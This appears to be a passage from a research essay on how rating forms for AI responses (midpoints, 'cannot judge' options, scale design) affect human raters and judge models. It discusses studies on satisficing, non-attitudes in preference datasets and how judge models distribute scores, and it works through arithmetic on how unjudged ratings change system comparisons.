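Having the response on the screen gives people something to base an opinion on, as in the oil-spill study. It also gives them more to be torn about, such as a good tip about vinegar and a bad one about washing. So fewer 3s should come from people with no opinion, and more from people weighing good against bad. But a response can be hundreds of words long, so a rater saves far more time by skimming it than a respondent saves by skimming a survey question.

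A middle score often makes less sense when an attribute has a right answer, such as whether a database command exists. A rater who hasn't checked at least knows there is something to check, so "cannot judge" is an accurate answer. However, looking up several claims takes much longer than clicking 3, and raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* could search the internet but not use language models. Planted flaws should still discourage the laziest raters.

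Payment affects whether raters use a don't-know option honestly. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that workers need to be paid for choosing "unsure", or they have a reason to guess, though these payments leave less money for labels. For example, a rater who can't read the database code still has a reason to choose a number if "cannot judge" pays nothing. But if it pays the same as a score, choosing it is the quickest way to earn money.

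Paid raters may also have a different idea of what counts as a safe answer. In Krosnick's account, the midpoint is safe because it is easy to defend. A rater who could lose work for disagreeing with others is safer giving the score that others usually give. HelpSteer2, with its screening for agreement, is an example. Wang and colleagues report an average helpfulness score of 2.87 on the 0-to-4 scale, with a standard deviation of 1.27. For someone who gives every response the same score c, the average squared gap from the other scores is

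1.27² + (2.87 − c)².

This is about 2.4 if the person always gives the midpoint, 2, but 1.6 if they always give a 3, "mostly helpful". Someone who wanted to avoid standing out would therefore always give a 3, and a developer checking for too many midpoints would miss them. The developer could detect this rater with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for anyone who never varies their score.

Guidelines that define every scale point should make hidden don't knows less common. In HelpSteer3, a 3 for coherence means that the response is a little unclear, perhaps because it contradicts itself or includes a lot of irrelevant content, so someone who gives a 3 to avoid taking a position has recorded a complaint. But the definition only helps if raters know it, and Eckman and her co-authors cite research showing that respondents tend not to read instructions or open definitions, especially when they think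 they already know what a word means, as with "helpful". The HelpSteer3 guidelines also define 25 scale points and add 12 tick boxes, which is a lot to remember. Printing a short definition beside each button would probably help more than adding another page of guidelines.

### Three kinds of judgment

Eckman (2025), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, contrasts objective tasks, such as naming the animal in a photo, with human feedback on model responses, which is subjective and "a lot like surveys". The distinction is useful, but feedback on responses also includes factual checks. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) makes finer distinctions in its interview questions for people who run labelling projects, which cover cases where the correct label seemed ambiguous, impossible to determine from the available information, or subjective.

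For ratings of model responses, it helps to separate facts the rater can check, facts the rater can't check, and judgments that depend on values.

When a user pastes in a news article and asks for a summary, the rater can check the facts by comparing each sentence of the summary with the article. A middle score for the whole summary means that some of it is right and some is wrong. For a single claim, a middle score more likely means that the rater didn't finish checking. "Cannot judge" usually means that the item has a problem, such as a garbled sentence, so someone should look at the item before replacing the rater.

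Raters seem to rarely need a "don't know" option when they check claims against source articles. For *VeriTrail* (2025), researchers hired freelancers to check claims against nine or ten articles. Only 1.6% of the labels were "I Don't Understand the Claim", and another 1.6% were for conflicting evidence that the rater couldn't resolve. However, the researchers used the majority label for only 81% of claims. They supplied their own for the rest, because the raters had no majority, had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions, or would have needed other articles. For checks like these, carelessness is a bigger concern than raters having no opinion.

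**Facts beyond the rater's expertise.** The database answer also makes factual claims, but most people can't check them. When someone who can't read the code gives it a 3, the rating means "don't know", whatever the guidelines say a 3 means. That rater should choose "cannot judge", and the developer should send the response to someone else. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) describes a similar problem when a language model predicts customers' satisfaction from support conversations, where a predicted 3 often reflects too little evidence rather than mixed feelings.

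Raters don't always recognise when they know too little to judge a response. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which labellers' confidence was usually a reliable guide, but also research showing that unskilled people overestimate their abilities. Someone who has written a few simple database queries may give the answer a 5 because it looks like code they have seen. That person won't press a "cannot judge" button, so offering one can't replace testing raters on the subject first.

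Some judgments depend on values. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to tell a dying relative a comforting lie, and the model sets out both sides without choosing one. Some raters will find this respectful and others evasive. A rating of 3 could come from someone who is torn, thinks it depends on the family, or finds the response moderately good. "Cannot judge" could mean that the rater has no view or prefers not to reveal it. Sending the response to an expert won't settle the matter.

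The survey findings should apply best to this kind of judgment, because the developer is asking for an opinion. Here, removing people who decline to answer can also change whose values the data represent. In *D3CODE* (2024), people from several regions rated whether texts were offensive, and could answer "I don't understand". Women chose this for about 5% of texts on average, compared with 3% for men, and people aged 50 or over chose it slightly more often than younger people. The researchers removed these answers before their other analyses. This probably had little effect on the results because the gaps were so small, but a group that declined much more often would lose much of its influence.

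Rating one response can require all three kinds of judgment. Anyone can see whether the stain advice mentions drying the jumper. Knowing whether vinegar damages wool takes some expertise, and how much a shrunken jumper matters depends on what the rater cares about. If raters score only helpfulness, nobody can tell which judgment led a rater to give a 3.

### What happens when researchers change the form

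No published experiment appears to have randomly offered or withheld a midpoint or a don't-know option when people rate single model responses. The closest experiments used tweets.

In *Improving labeling through social science insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 people each labelled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The researchers compared three ways of asking the question, each with and without a "don't know" option. Eckman and colleagues report that fewer than 3% chose this option when it was offered, and that it didn't affect the overall distribution of labels.

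The second finding follows almost automatically from the first, because if less than 3% of the labels became "don't know", the share of any other label couldn't fall by as much as 3 percentage points as a result. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people didn't use the option as an easy way out, but it can't show whether the remaining labels were more accurate. Labelling twenty tweets is also much less tiring than rating three hundred long responses, so people might use the option differently in the longer task.

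Eckman and her co-authors call this evidence preliminary. They also mention a study in which labellers marked their answers as "uncertain" more often for some genres of text, and a model performed poorly on the same genres, which suggests the option helps identify hard items. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), a later study of image labelling, states without qualification that an "unsure" option doesn't encourage satisficing, and cites earlier work for this.

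Another crowdsourcing experiment suggests that people will decline to answer under some conditions. In *Millionaire* (2018), workers completed 99.7% of a task about dog breeds on the ordinary form but only 58% on a form that let them skip questions. On a task with speech clips, completion fell from 58% on the ordinary form to 30% on the form that allowed skipping. Some of the missing answers would presumably have been guesses, so the drop isn't necessarily a loss. But it would be a mistake to plan a project on the assumption that only 3% of raters will ever decline to answer.

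The tweet experiment also found evidence that labels depend on which tweets people saw earlier. Eckman, Beck and colleagues reported in a 2022 presentation, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, that people labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful ones, but 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. Survey researchers call this a contrast effect. Similarly, a rater who has just read ten terrible answers might give mediocre stain advice a 4.

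Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, went further and tested whether the form affects models trained on the labels. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five versions of a labelling task. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and every one of the 3,000 tweets got three sets of labels per version. The definitions were the same throughout, and only the arrangement of the questions changed:

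| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

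In version A, people selected any label that applied, and they used each label less often than people given the other versions. Satisficing theory would predict this, because someone who has ticked one box can move on without considering the other. In versions D and E, people applied each label less often when it came in the second round. They may have been tired by then, or the first round may have changed what they considered offensive or hateful.

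Kern and colleagues then trained copies of BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version. They measured each model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on tweets that have the label and on tweets that don't. For offensive language, the model trained on version A scored 0.772 on a test set that combined all five versions, while the others scored between 0.792 and 0.802. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 0.681 to 0.704, with the version A model in the middle.

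The model trained on version A did worst at predicting offensive language even when the test labels came from version A alone. Its result on the combined test set therefore can't be explained just by the fact that four-fifths of those labels came from versions B to E. The form seems to have affected what the model learned, but the test doesn't show which labels were right, because it used people's labels as the standard.

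The majority labels for individual tweets also differed between versions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Not all of this disagreement comes from the form, because with only three people per tweet, two groups using the same version would often have disagreed too.

These experiments are good evidence that layout and order matter for labels, as they do for survey answers. They aren't evidence of what a midpoint does, because none of the versions had one. Rating a response from 1 to 5 also leaves more room for compromise than deciding whether a tweet is hateful.

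### Do some raters have no preference to record?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the human feedback used to train models consists of non-attitudes in Converse's sense. Like Converse, they looked for people who gave different answers to the same question. Few rating datasets allow this check, because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice.

In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In the most striking case, a rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

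They conclude that inconsistency is routine because the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. But only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent, so the less consistent half of raters supplied at most about 36% of the pairs (0.20 / 0.56). Many of those raters probably had only a few pairs each, which would make their individual rates unreliable.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the message and response were identical both times. They counted 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as preferences that the rater had formed on the spot. In one of those 14, the same person scored a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 the other. The rater may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other.

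The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers selected because the scores disagreed, so it is not the share of all human feedback that is meaningless. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4% of the 683 pairs, though the true figure could be higher because the researchers didn't classify most of the inconsistent pairs.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a non-attitude from a preference made up on the spot by whether the content gives people any plausible basis for a preference. They then report that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, which follows largely from the definition. Someone who rated a greeting inconsistently may have known that it was fine and not cared what number to give it. If so, the item was pointless, and a "cannot judge" button wouldn't have helped.

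Their second dataset, PluriHarms, has ratings of how harmful users' requests are, rather than ratings of responses. A hundred people rated seven pairs of similar requests. In three of the pairs, the requests meant the same thing in different words, yet 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

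Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a reaction to the wording. A lack of expertise could also explain it, because someone who knows little about reactors might think the second request was about running one efficiently. The overall result is based on only three pairs, so one confusing request could have a large effect on it.

They found that inconsistent raters were more lenient, so inconsistency can't be treated as random noise that cancels out. People with below-median inconsistency rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

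But this doesn't show that the filtered verdicts were better. Someone who scores every request between 90 and 100 can never give two scores that differ by 15 points, so they will look perfectly consistent and very strict even if they haven't read the requests. Filtering by consistency would keep people like this, and they could account for part of the link between consistency and strictness.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another, that nobody knows how common non-attitudes are in other collections, and that filtering may not improve reward models. They argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, but people who skim can also pass these checks.

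Other ratings have been much more stable. In the study of model homogeneity described earlier, people's repeat ratings on five-point scales differed by no more than about a third of a point on average. In PRISM, the average difference was 23.7 points out of 100, or nearly a full point on a five-point scale. The tasks differed in many ways, but the gap is a good reason for a project to have some raters score a few responses twice instead of relying on a figure from another dataset.

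### What real rating forms offer

Existing collections give raters very different ways to express doubt. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, had more than 13,500 volunteers write and rate messages. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe. The table compares these with the collections already described:

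| Collection | Main scale | Way to express doubt | How often raters used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, by Kilcher and colleagues | Five points, with only the ends described | Skip the item | – |
| DICES, by Aroyo and colleagues | "No" or "Yes" to each safety question | "Unsure" | 6% of overall verdicts |
| HelpSteer2, by Wang and colleagues | 0 to 4, with every point defined | "Not confident/Unsure" box for correctness | – |
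| *D3CODE* | Offensiveness | "I don't understand" | About 3% to 6%, depending on the group |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 1 to 5, with every point defined | Flag and skip certain tasks | – |
| *VeriTrail* | Whether articles support a claim | "I Don't Understand the Claim" | 1.6% of labels |

Few figures are available on how often raters used a "don't know" option in the collections that most resemble the jumper form. The available rates are mostly lower than those in the surveys, where it was common for 15% or more of people to say "don't know". This fits the prediction that people need the option less when they can read what they are judging. It could also mean that paid raters feel they are supposed to answer.

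In DICES, each of 123 raters answered 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater's overall verdict on a conversation as "unsafe" if the rater answered "Yes" to any question, and as "unsure" if there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure". The 6% of verdicts that were "unsure" therefore excludes cases where a rater was unsure about one question but answered "Yes" to another. If each "unsure" verdict came from a single "Unsure" answer, raters could have chosen "Unsure" for as few as 0.4% of their individual answers.

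Raters who rarely say they are unsure aren't necessarily right. In-house safety experts also judged the DICES conversations, and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The most common disagreement was over conversations that the expert called unsafe and the majority called safe. Some raters may have missed problems that an expert would notice, while others may have noticed them and considered them harmless. Neither group would feel unsure, so an "Unsure" button wouldn't help tell them apart.

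Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, which included answering suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. The 6% figure is based on the remaining 104. Low-effort answering was therefore common enough to matter, even though raters could easily choose "Unsure".

OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to research the facts and to skip a reply if they couldn't determine whether it was valid. But volunteers also earned points for completing tasks, and the points put them on public leaderboards. Someone who skipped a reply presumably earned nothing for the time spent reading it. So unpaid raters can have a reason to guess too. They can also get bored, as 41% of the 270 contributors who answered a survey agreed that the tasks were repetitive. (Another 37% neither agreed nor disagreed.)

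The box in HelpSteer2 works like the confidence question discussed earlier, because raters tick it in addition to giving a score. Under the guidelines, they should tick it when they can't verify key information in the response, but they still have to choose a score, which may be meaningless.

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 also tried to keep raters away from responses they couldn't judge. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts containing code, because their raters weren't programmers, and told raters to flag and skip any that remained. For HelpSteer3, they hired people with software engineering experience to judge code and people with relevant degrees to judge science questions. Raters also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Low rates of doubt in such collections are therefore weak evidence of how general raters would rate the database answer.

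The flags mostly describe the task, not what the rater knows. For example, a programmer who has never used Rust is still in the group that is supposed to judge code. Without a "cannot judge" option, this person might guess or give the middle score.

These guidelines define the middle of a single-response scale, and none of them seems to warn raters against using it. HelpSteer3 makes the midpoint less attractive as a shortcut by requiring an explanation of 50 to 250 words for every helpfulness score, beginning with a set phrase such as "The response is partially helpful". A 3 therefore takes as much writing as a 1 or a 5, and possibly more thought, because the rater has to say what was good and what was bad.

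Pressure against middle answers is easier to find in pairwise comparisons. HelpSteer3 raters had to say which response was better and could not call a tie. On the general, science and coding tasks, they most often called one response "better", while on the multilingual tasks they gave more "slightly better" verdicts. A different company supplied the multilingual raters. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, but they also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses.

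A company that can teach raters to avoid "slightly better" can presumably also teach them to avoid a 3. This wouldn't appear in published guidelines if it happened in training sessions or feedback from a supervisor. A developer who buys ratings should ask what the company told its raters about middle scores, and whether they could lose work for giving too many.

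## Do judge models favour the middle or avoid saying they cannot tell?

A developer who can't afford enough human raters can have a judge model score the stain advice. The prompt usually contains the user's question, the response and a rubric defining each score from 1 to 5. The judge may write out some reasoning before giving a score.

### From probabilities to a score

Language models produce text by giving every possible next word or symbol a probability. At the point where the score goes, the judge therefore has a probability for each number from 1 to 5. The developer can take the most probable number, draw one at random using the probabilities, or calculate an average in which each score counts in proportion to its probability:

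weighted score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅.

Suppose a judge produces these probabilities for two responses:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database answer | 45% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 1 | 2.9 |
| Stain advice | 0% | 12% | 86% | 2% | 0% | 3 | 2.9 |

For the database answer, most of the probability is on 1 or 5, perhaps because the answer's quality depends on whether one command works. The most probable score is 1, and a random draw would give a 3 only 5% of the time, yet the weighted score is 2.9. The stain advice also gets 2.9, but because the judge would nearly always give it a 3. A developer who stores only the weighted score can't tell the two apart. The standard deviation would distinguish them, since it is 1.87 for the database answer and 0.36 for the stain advice.

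If a judge reasons before scoring, it often settles on one number in its reasoning, so the final probabilities can hide how much the score would vary between runs. Repeating the whole request shows more of this variation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten scores per response from several judge models, and about a fifth or more of the scores differed from the judge's most common score for that response. Ties were also frequent. On a 1-to-5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred in only 50.1% of pairs. Newer judges still vary somewhat, and in a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its own verdict on 71 of 82 items.

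How the developer asks for the score can matter more than how they read the probabilities. The same study tested Jev, a classifier-like model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev rated chatbot turns as "No", "Somewhat" or "Yes". When it chose between the three levels, its most probable answer matched the human label 56.2% of the time, and its rounded weighted average matched 55.4% of the time. When it assessed each level's description separately, the figures were 64.6% and 66.7%.

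Jev's share of "Somewhat" ratings also rose, from 11.2% when it chose between levels to 29.1% when it assessed each level separately. But the 29.1% comes from rounded averages, and an even split between "No" and "Yes" rounds to "Somewhat". Some of those middle scores may therefore come from probabilities split between low and high levels, as with the 2.9 for the database answer.

### Which scores judges overuse

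*G-Eval* (2023), which introduced an early method for scoring text with GPT-4, noted that one score could dominate, such as 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. It proposed the weighted score partly for this reason. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) still warns of the problem, but its own judge's scores clustered towards the ends of the scale. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on four graded qualities, including helpfulness and naturalness, and was within one level of the reference score 85% to 93% of the time.

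The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* didn't overuse the middle either. Individual people chose "Somewhat" 26.5% of the time when rating the chatbot turns, compared with 24.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 13.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 10.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These three models had instructions not to default to middle options when uncertain, which may have lowered their figures. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Jev didn't have them and still chose the middle only 11.2% of the time when picking between levels.

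On essays by English learners, the three judges avoided the top of the scale instead. Levels 4 and 5 made up 36.3% of the human labels but no more than 4.2% of any judge's ratings. For grammar, Luna gave 192 of 258 essays the lowest level, which the human raters had used once in 516 ratings. The trained raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' rubric. The rubric also described level 5 on every quality as "native-like facility", a phrase that the original rubric used only for the top overall score.

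Harsh scoring can make a judge look worse than a rule that predicts the same score for every response. On a sample of HelpSteer2 responses, the three judges matched the human scores exactly between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time, while a constant prediction matched 60.0%.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that judge models avoid extreme scores. Several models scored 597 clock drawings, which are used to screen for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22% of the drawings that deserved one, and a 4 to most of the rest. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Showing it 30 scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0.

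Any rater who makes mistakes will make some errors towards the centre, because a wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with a vision model trained on the task. Errors towards the centre made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's, but GPT-5 also made larger errors on average, so the comparison doesn't isolate a preference for the middle.

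The paper also argues that GPT-5 could recognise a 5, because it gave that score to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. This seems to be evidence against the claim, since GPT-5 gave 5s slightly more often to drawings that deserved a 4 than to those that deserved a 5, and so may not have been able to tell them apart. The scores also clustered at 1 and 4, and a 0-to-5 scale has no middle score to choose.

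Sunkavalli found that whether judge models favour the middle depends on the task. To avoid mistaking random error for a pull towards the centre, Sunkavalli sorted student essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with a second rater. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges were harsher than the second rater on strong essays, relative to how they treated weak ones. Another set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse.

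Individual models can also favour particular scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that one judge favoured 4. Reordering the rubric or changing the score labels generally left judges' overall score distributions similar, though it affected the small model Qwen3-8B more. A judge could favour 4 because of the numeral itself or because of what it stands for. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) separates these explanations by reversing the scale, so that a high number means a bad response, and checking whether the scores change more than when the same judge repeats the original task.

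A much smaller study suggests that model judges leave some labels unused. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested whether altering a model's internal activity corrected its false answers. A language model and two people sorted the results into five categories, such as "corrected", "partial" and "degraded". Across fifty judgments, the model used three categories, one person used four and the other used all five. Davide and Collovà called this a systematic difference and replaced the model with a person.

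The model never chose "degraded" or "already correct". But the final labels mark only three answers as degraded and none as already correct, so three answers may explain the difference between its choices and the final labels. Davide and Collovà also renamed "already correct" after the first round because its original name, "no regression", was confusing. The categories describe outcomes, so an unused one doesn't mean the model avoided a low or high score.

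### Do judges straight-line?

Judge models can let one impression affect several scores, but they don't seem to do it more than trained people. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the correlations that suggest this halo effect were weaker for the typical judge than for either of the two trained raters, on both sets of essays that allowed the comparison. Judges varied a lot, but none showed stronger correlations than the worse of the two raters on either set. These correlations don't measure how often a judge gives a response five identical scores.

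Scoring each attribute in a separate request reduced the overlap in Sunkavalli's test, but less overlap doesn't guarantee better scores. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *PRIMEAPE* that judging criteria separately in pairwise comparisons had little average effect on agreement with people. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, judging criteria separately reduced agreement for all twelve models. These results may not apply to absolute ratings, but a developer who splits up the form should check accuracy as well as correlations.

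### What a different scale changes

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate about 500 sentences each for toxicity and positivity. The models used scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and the researchers converted all scores to the 1-to-7 range to compare them with people's average ratings.

The −3 to 3 scale caused the most trouble, raising toxicity scores by 0.31 points on average. Changing the scale alone could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Among the other scales, the choice moved toxicity averages by only about 0.07 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that judges read 0 as "neutral". Toxicity is unipolar, so a harmless sentence belongs at −3, but a judge that treats 0 as "not toxic" will put it halfway up the scale. Similarly, people in the German survey read −5 as outright failure. The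 advice to match the numbers to the kind of scale seems to apply to models too. Longer prompts that defined the scores reduced the problem.

Finer scales did slightly better, with an average error of 0.44 points on the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales and 0.55 on the other two. But one of the other two was the troublesome −3 to 3 scale, so the gain from having more points may be smaller than it looks. All four scales have a midpoint, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without one.

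### When the judge can decline

Judge models rarely use a don't-know option on ordinary material. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the three judges could answer that they couldn't assess a criterion. None did so on 1,225 yes-or-no judgments of chemistry answers and medical chatbot replies. On the other 3,778, each judge declined 12 to 29 times, less than 1%. The prompts told them to use the option rarely, or not to use it when they had some evidence, so the low rates may partly reflect those instructions.

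The judges declined to answer mostly on one question, whether a chatbot "is able to recover from errors that it makes". They declined on 11, 20 and 14 of the 25 dialogues. The question doesn't apply if the chatbot made no errors, and people also answered "N/A" 23.2% of the time, mostly for that reason. Jev tended to give "N/A" more probability on dialogues where more people chose it (a rank correlation of 0.62). So the judges mostly used the option to say that the question didn't apply, rather than that they didn't know the answer.

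Jev also declined to rate the reply "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." for correctness, which makes sense because it contains little that could be correct or incorrect. The human raters had no option to decline on that form.

Judges can decline far more often when something is wrong with the item. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges of images and text on material altered to expose their biases, and allowed "N/A" if the instruction or response was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. Some judges gave "N/A" for more than half of the items with one kind of alteration, but their scores on the rest were as unreliable as before. A judge that gives "N/A" for a garbled prompt may therefore still give a confident score to database code it has misinterpreted.

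### When more than one rating is reasonable

One person might rate the answer about lying to a dying relative 2 for being evasive, and another might rate it 5 for being respectful. If the developer averages the two scores and rounds up to 4, a judge that gives a 2 counts as wrong, even though it agrees with one of them.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used two dialogue datasets with three human raters per reply, and compared each person's rating with the rounded average of the other two. When the three raters didn't all agree, the rating matched that average only 34.4% of the time on one dataset and 42.0% on the other. A judge model with low accuracy on such replies may be doing no worse than a person.

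Whether a judge appears to score too low can depend on how the labels are rounded. Of the learner essays' labels, 46.8% were averages halfway between two levels. When the researchers rounded those halves up, Perplexity's Decider, another model of Jev's type, seemed to score the essays 0.46 levels too low. The gap was 0.23 levels against the unrounded averages, and it disappeared when they rounded the halves down.

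Asking several judge models doesn't recover the range of human opinion, because the models can agree on items where people disagree. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. In the six datasets with individual ratings from several people, 62 of the 72 errors were on items where people had disagreed, which isn't surprising by itself because disagreement was common in these datasets. But across all seven datasets, the three language-model judges gave the same "wrong" answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent.

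A judge's probabilities might show which items are open to dispute, but so far they are a weak guide even to its own errors. When a correct verdict was compared with an incorrect one, Jev's confidence was higher for the correct verdict 57% to 70% of the time on six datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. On the learner essays, it was no better than guessing.

### Is it satisficing?

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, argues that satisficing is a useful way to think about models that label text. In Li's account, a model may fall back on frequent patterns instead of working through the text, much as a survey respondent settles for an acceptable answer. Li had three Llama models sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then shuffled the options, moved them around or asked what the contribution was not. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and larger models were more stable.

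As with survey respondents, these tests are useful whatever explains the changes. Calling the changes satisficing also implies that the model saved effort and would have done better with more effort.

A model's closest equivalent to effort is probably the setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium settings on 600 judgments of whether an answer was correct, and average accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The judges saw the correct answer and averaged 96.5% accuracy, so this was an easy test.

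In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the three judges with reasoning set to high still scored lower than people on six of the seven datasets with graded scales, as they had with less reasoning. They also repeated 97.2% of Jev's most confident errors. If low effort had caused the harsh scores, more reasoning should have brought them closer to people's. More reasoning might still reduce use of the midpoint on some other task, which a developer could test by running the same judge at both settings.

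Fatigue has no clear counterpart in judge models either. A judge that gets each response in a separate request produces its 300th score by the same process as its first. If the developer puts many responses into one prompt, the earlier ones may influence the later scores, but people show such context effects even when they are not tired.

Two of Krosnick's three causes, difficulty and ability, apply to models, but motivation doesn't in any obvious way. Without motivation, the theory predicts little more than that weaker models do worse on harder items, which we would expect anyway.

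Zhang and colleagues suggest that cautious scores may instead come from training on human preferences, which could pass on people's tendency to avoid extreme ratings. They didn't test this, but comparing the same model's scores before and after that training would do so. If they are right, a model that gives a 4 to a perfect clock is following a learned habit rather than making too little effort. Showing it examples of what deserves a 5 would then probably help more than asking it to try harder.

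## How should neutral, missing and low-effort ratings be counted?

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two systems writes better answers. Raters give a 4 to 60 of system A's 100 responses and press "cannot judge" for the other 40. They score all 100 of system B's responses, with an average of 3.7. Which system wins depends on how the developer counts the 40:

| What the developer does with the 40 | A's average | Winner |
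|---|---|---|
| Enters a 3 for each | 3.6 | B |
| Drops them | 4.0 | A |
| Enters the average of A's other scores | 4.0 | A |
| Assumes they all deserved a 1 | 2.8 | B |
| Assumes they all deserved a 5 | 4.4 | A |

Without more information, the developer knows only that A's average would have been between 2.8 and 4.4. The width of this range is 4 points times the share of unjudged responses, so it is 1.6 points here but would be 0.12 if raters had declined 3% of the time. A wins if the 40 responses deserve an average above 3.25, since (100 × 3.7 − 60 × 4) / 40 = 3.25. An expert could score ten of the 40, chosen at random, to estimate that average. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.3 points, and A's overall average by only about 0.1.

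Entering a 3 for the unjudged responses assumes that they are moderately helpful on average, so it isn't neutral. It lowers A's score and would raise the score of a system that otherwise gets 2s. That system's score would rise further if more of its answers were impossible to follow.

Entering A's own average for the 40 gives the same result as dropping them but makes it look more precise than it is. If the 60 real scores had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average would be 0.13. Adding 40 copies of the average would cut it to 0.08 without adding any new judgments.

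Denman, Baldwin and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing "I Don't Know" Responses and Missing Survey Data*, compared four ways of handling "don't know" answers in a survey about health beliefs: dropping them, replacing them with the midpoint, replacing them with the mean, and having interviewers encourage people to use the scale. Encouragement cut the share of people with "don't know" answers from 55.7% to 19.6%. Correlations between beliefs and intentions were strongest with encouragement and weakest when the answers were dropped. Denman and colleagues recommend encouragement.

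Stronger correlations aren't always more accurate, though. If most people answer 4 to two questions, entering a 3 on both for someone who didn't know puts that person below most others on both, which can create a correlation between the questions. Kuha and colleagues also found that the answers people gave to opinion questions after such encouragement were often poor.

### When dropping is safe

Dropping unjudged responses leaves the average rating unbiased if the unjudged ones are, on average, as good as the judged ones. This would be true if, say, a random fault stopped some pages from loading, but not if raters skip responses that are hard to judge and those tend to be worse.

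The developer can correct for skipping that depends only on something known, such as the topic. Suppose A's 60 scores still average 4.0, but half of its 100 responses are household advice and half are about code. Raters scored 45 of the household responses, averaging 4.2, and 15 of the code responses, averaging 3.4. Household advice makes up three-quarters of the scores but only half of the responses, so the developer weights the two topics equally, which gives A an average of 3.8.

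This correction assumes the unjudged code answers are as good as the judged ones. If raters skipped the most tangled code and those 35 answers deserved an average of 2.8, A's true average would be about 3.6 and B would win after all.

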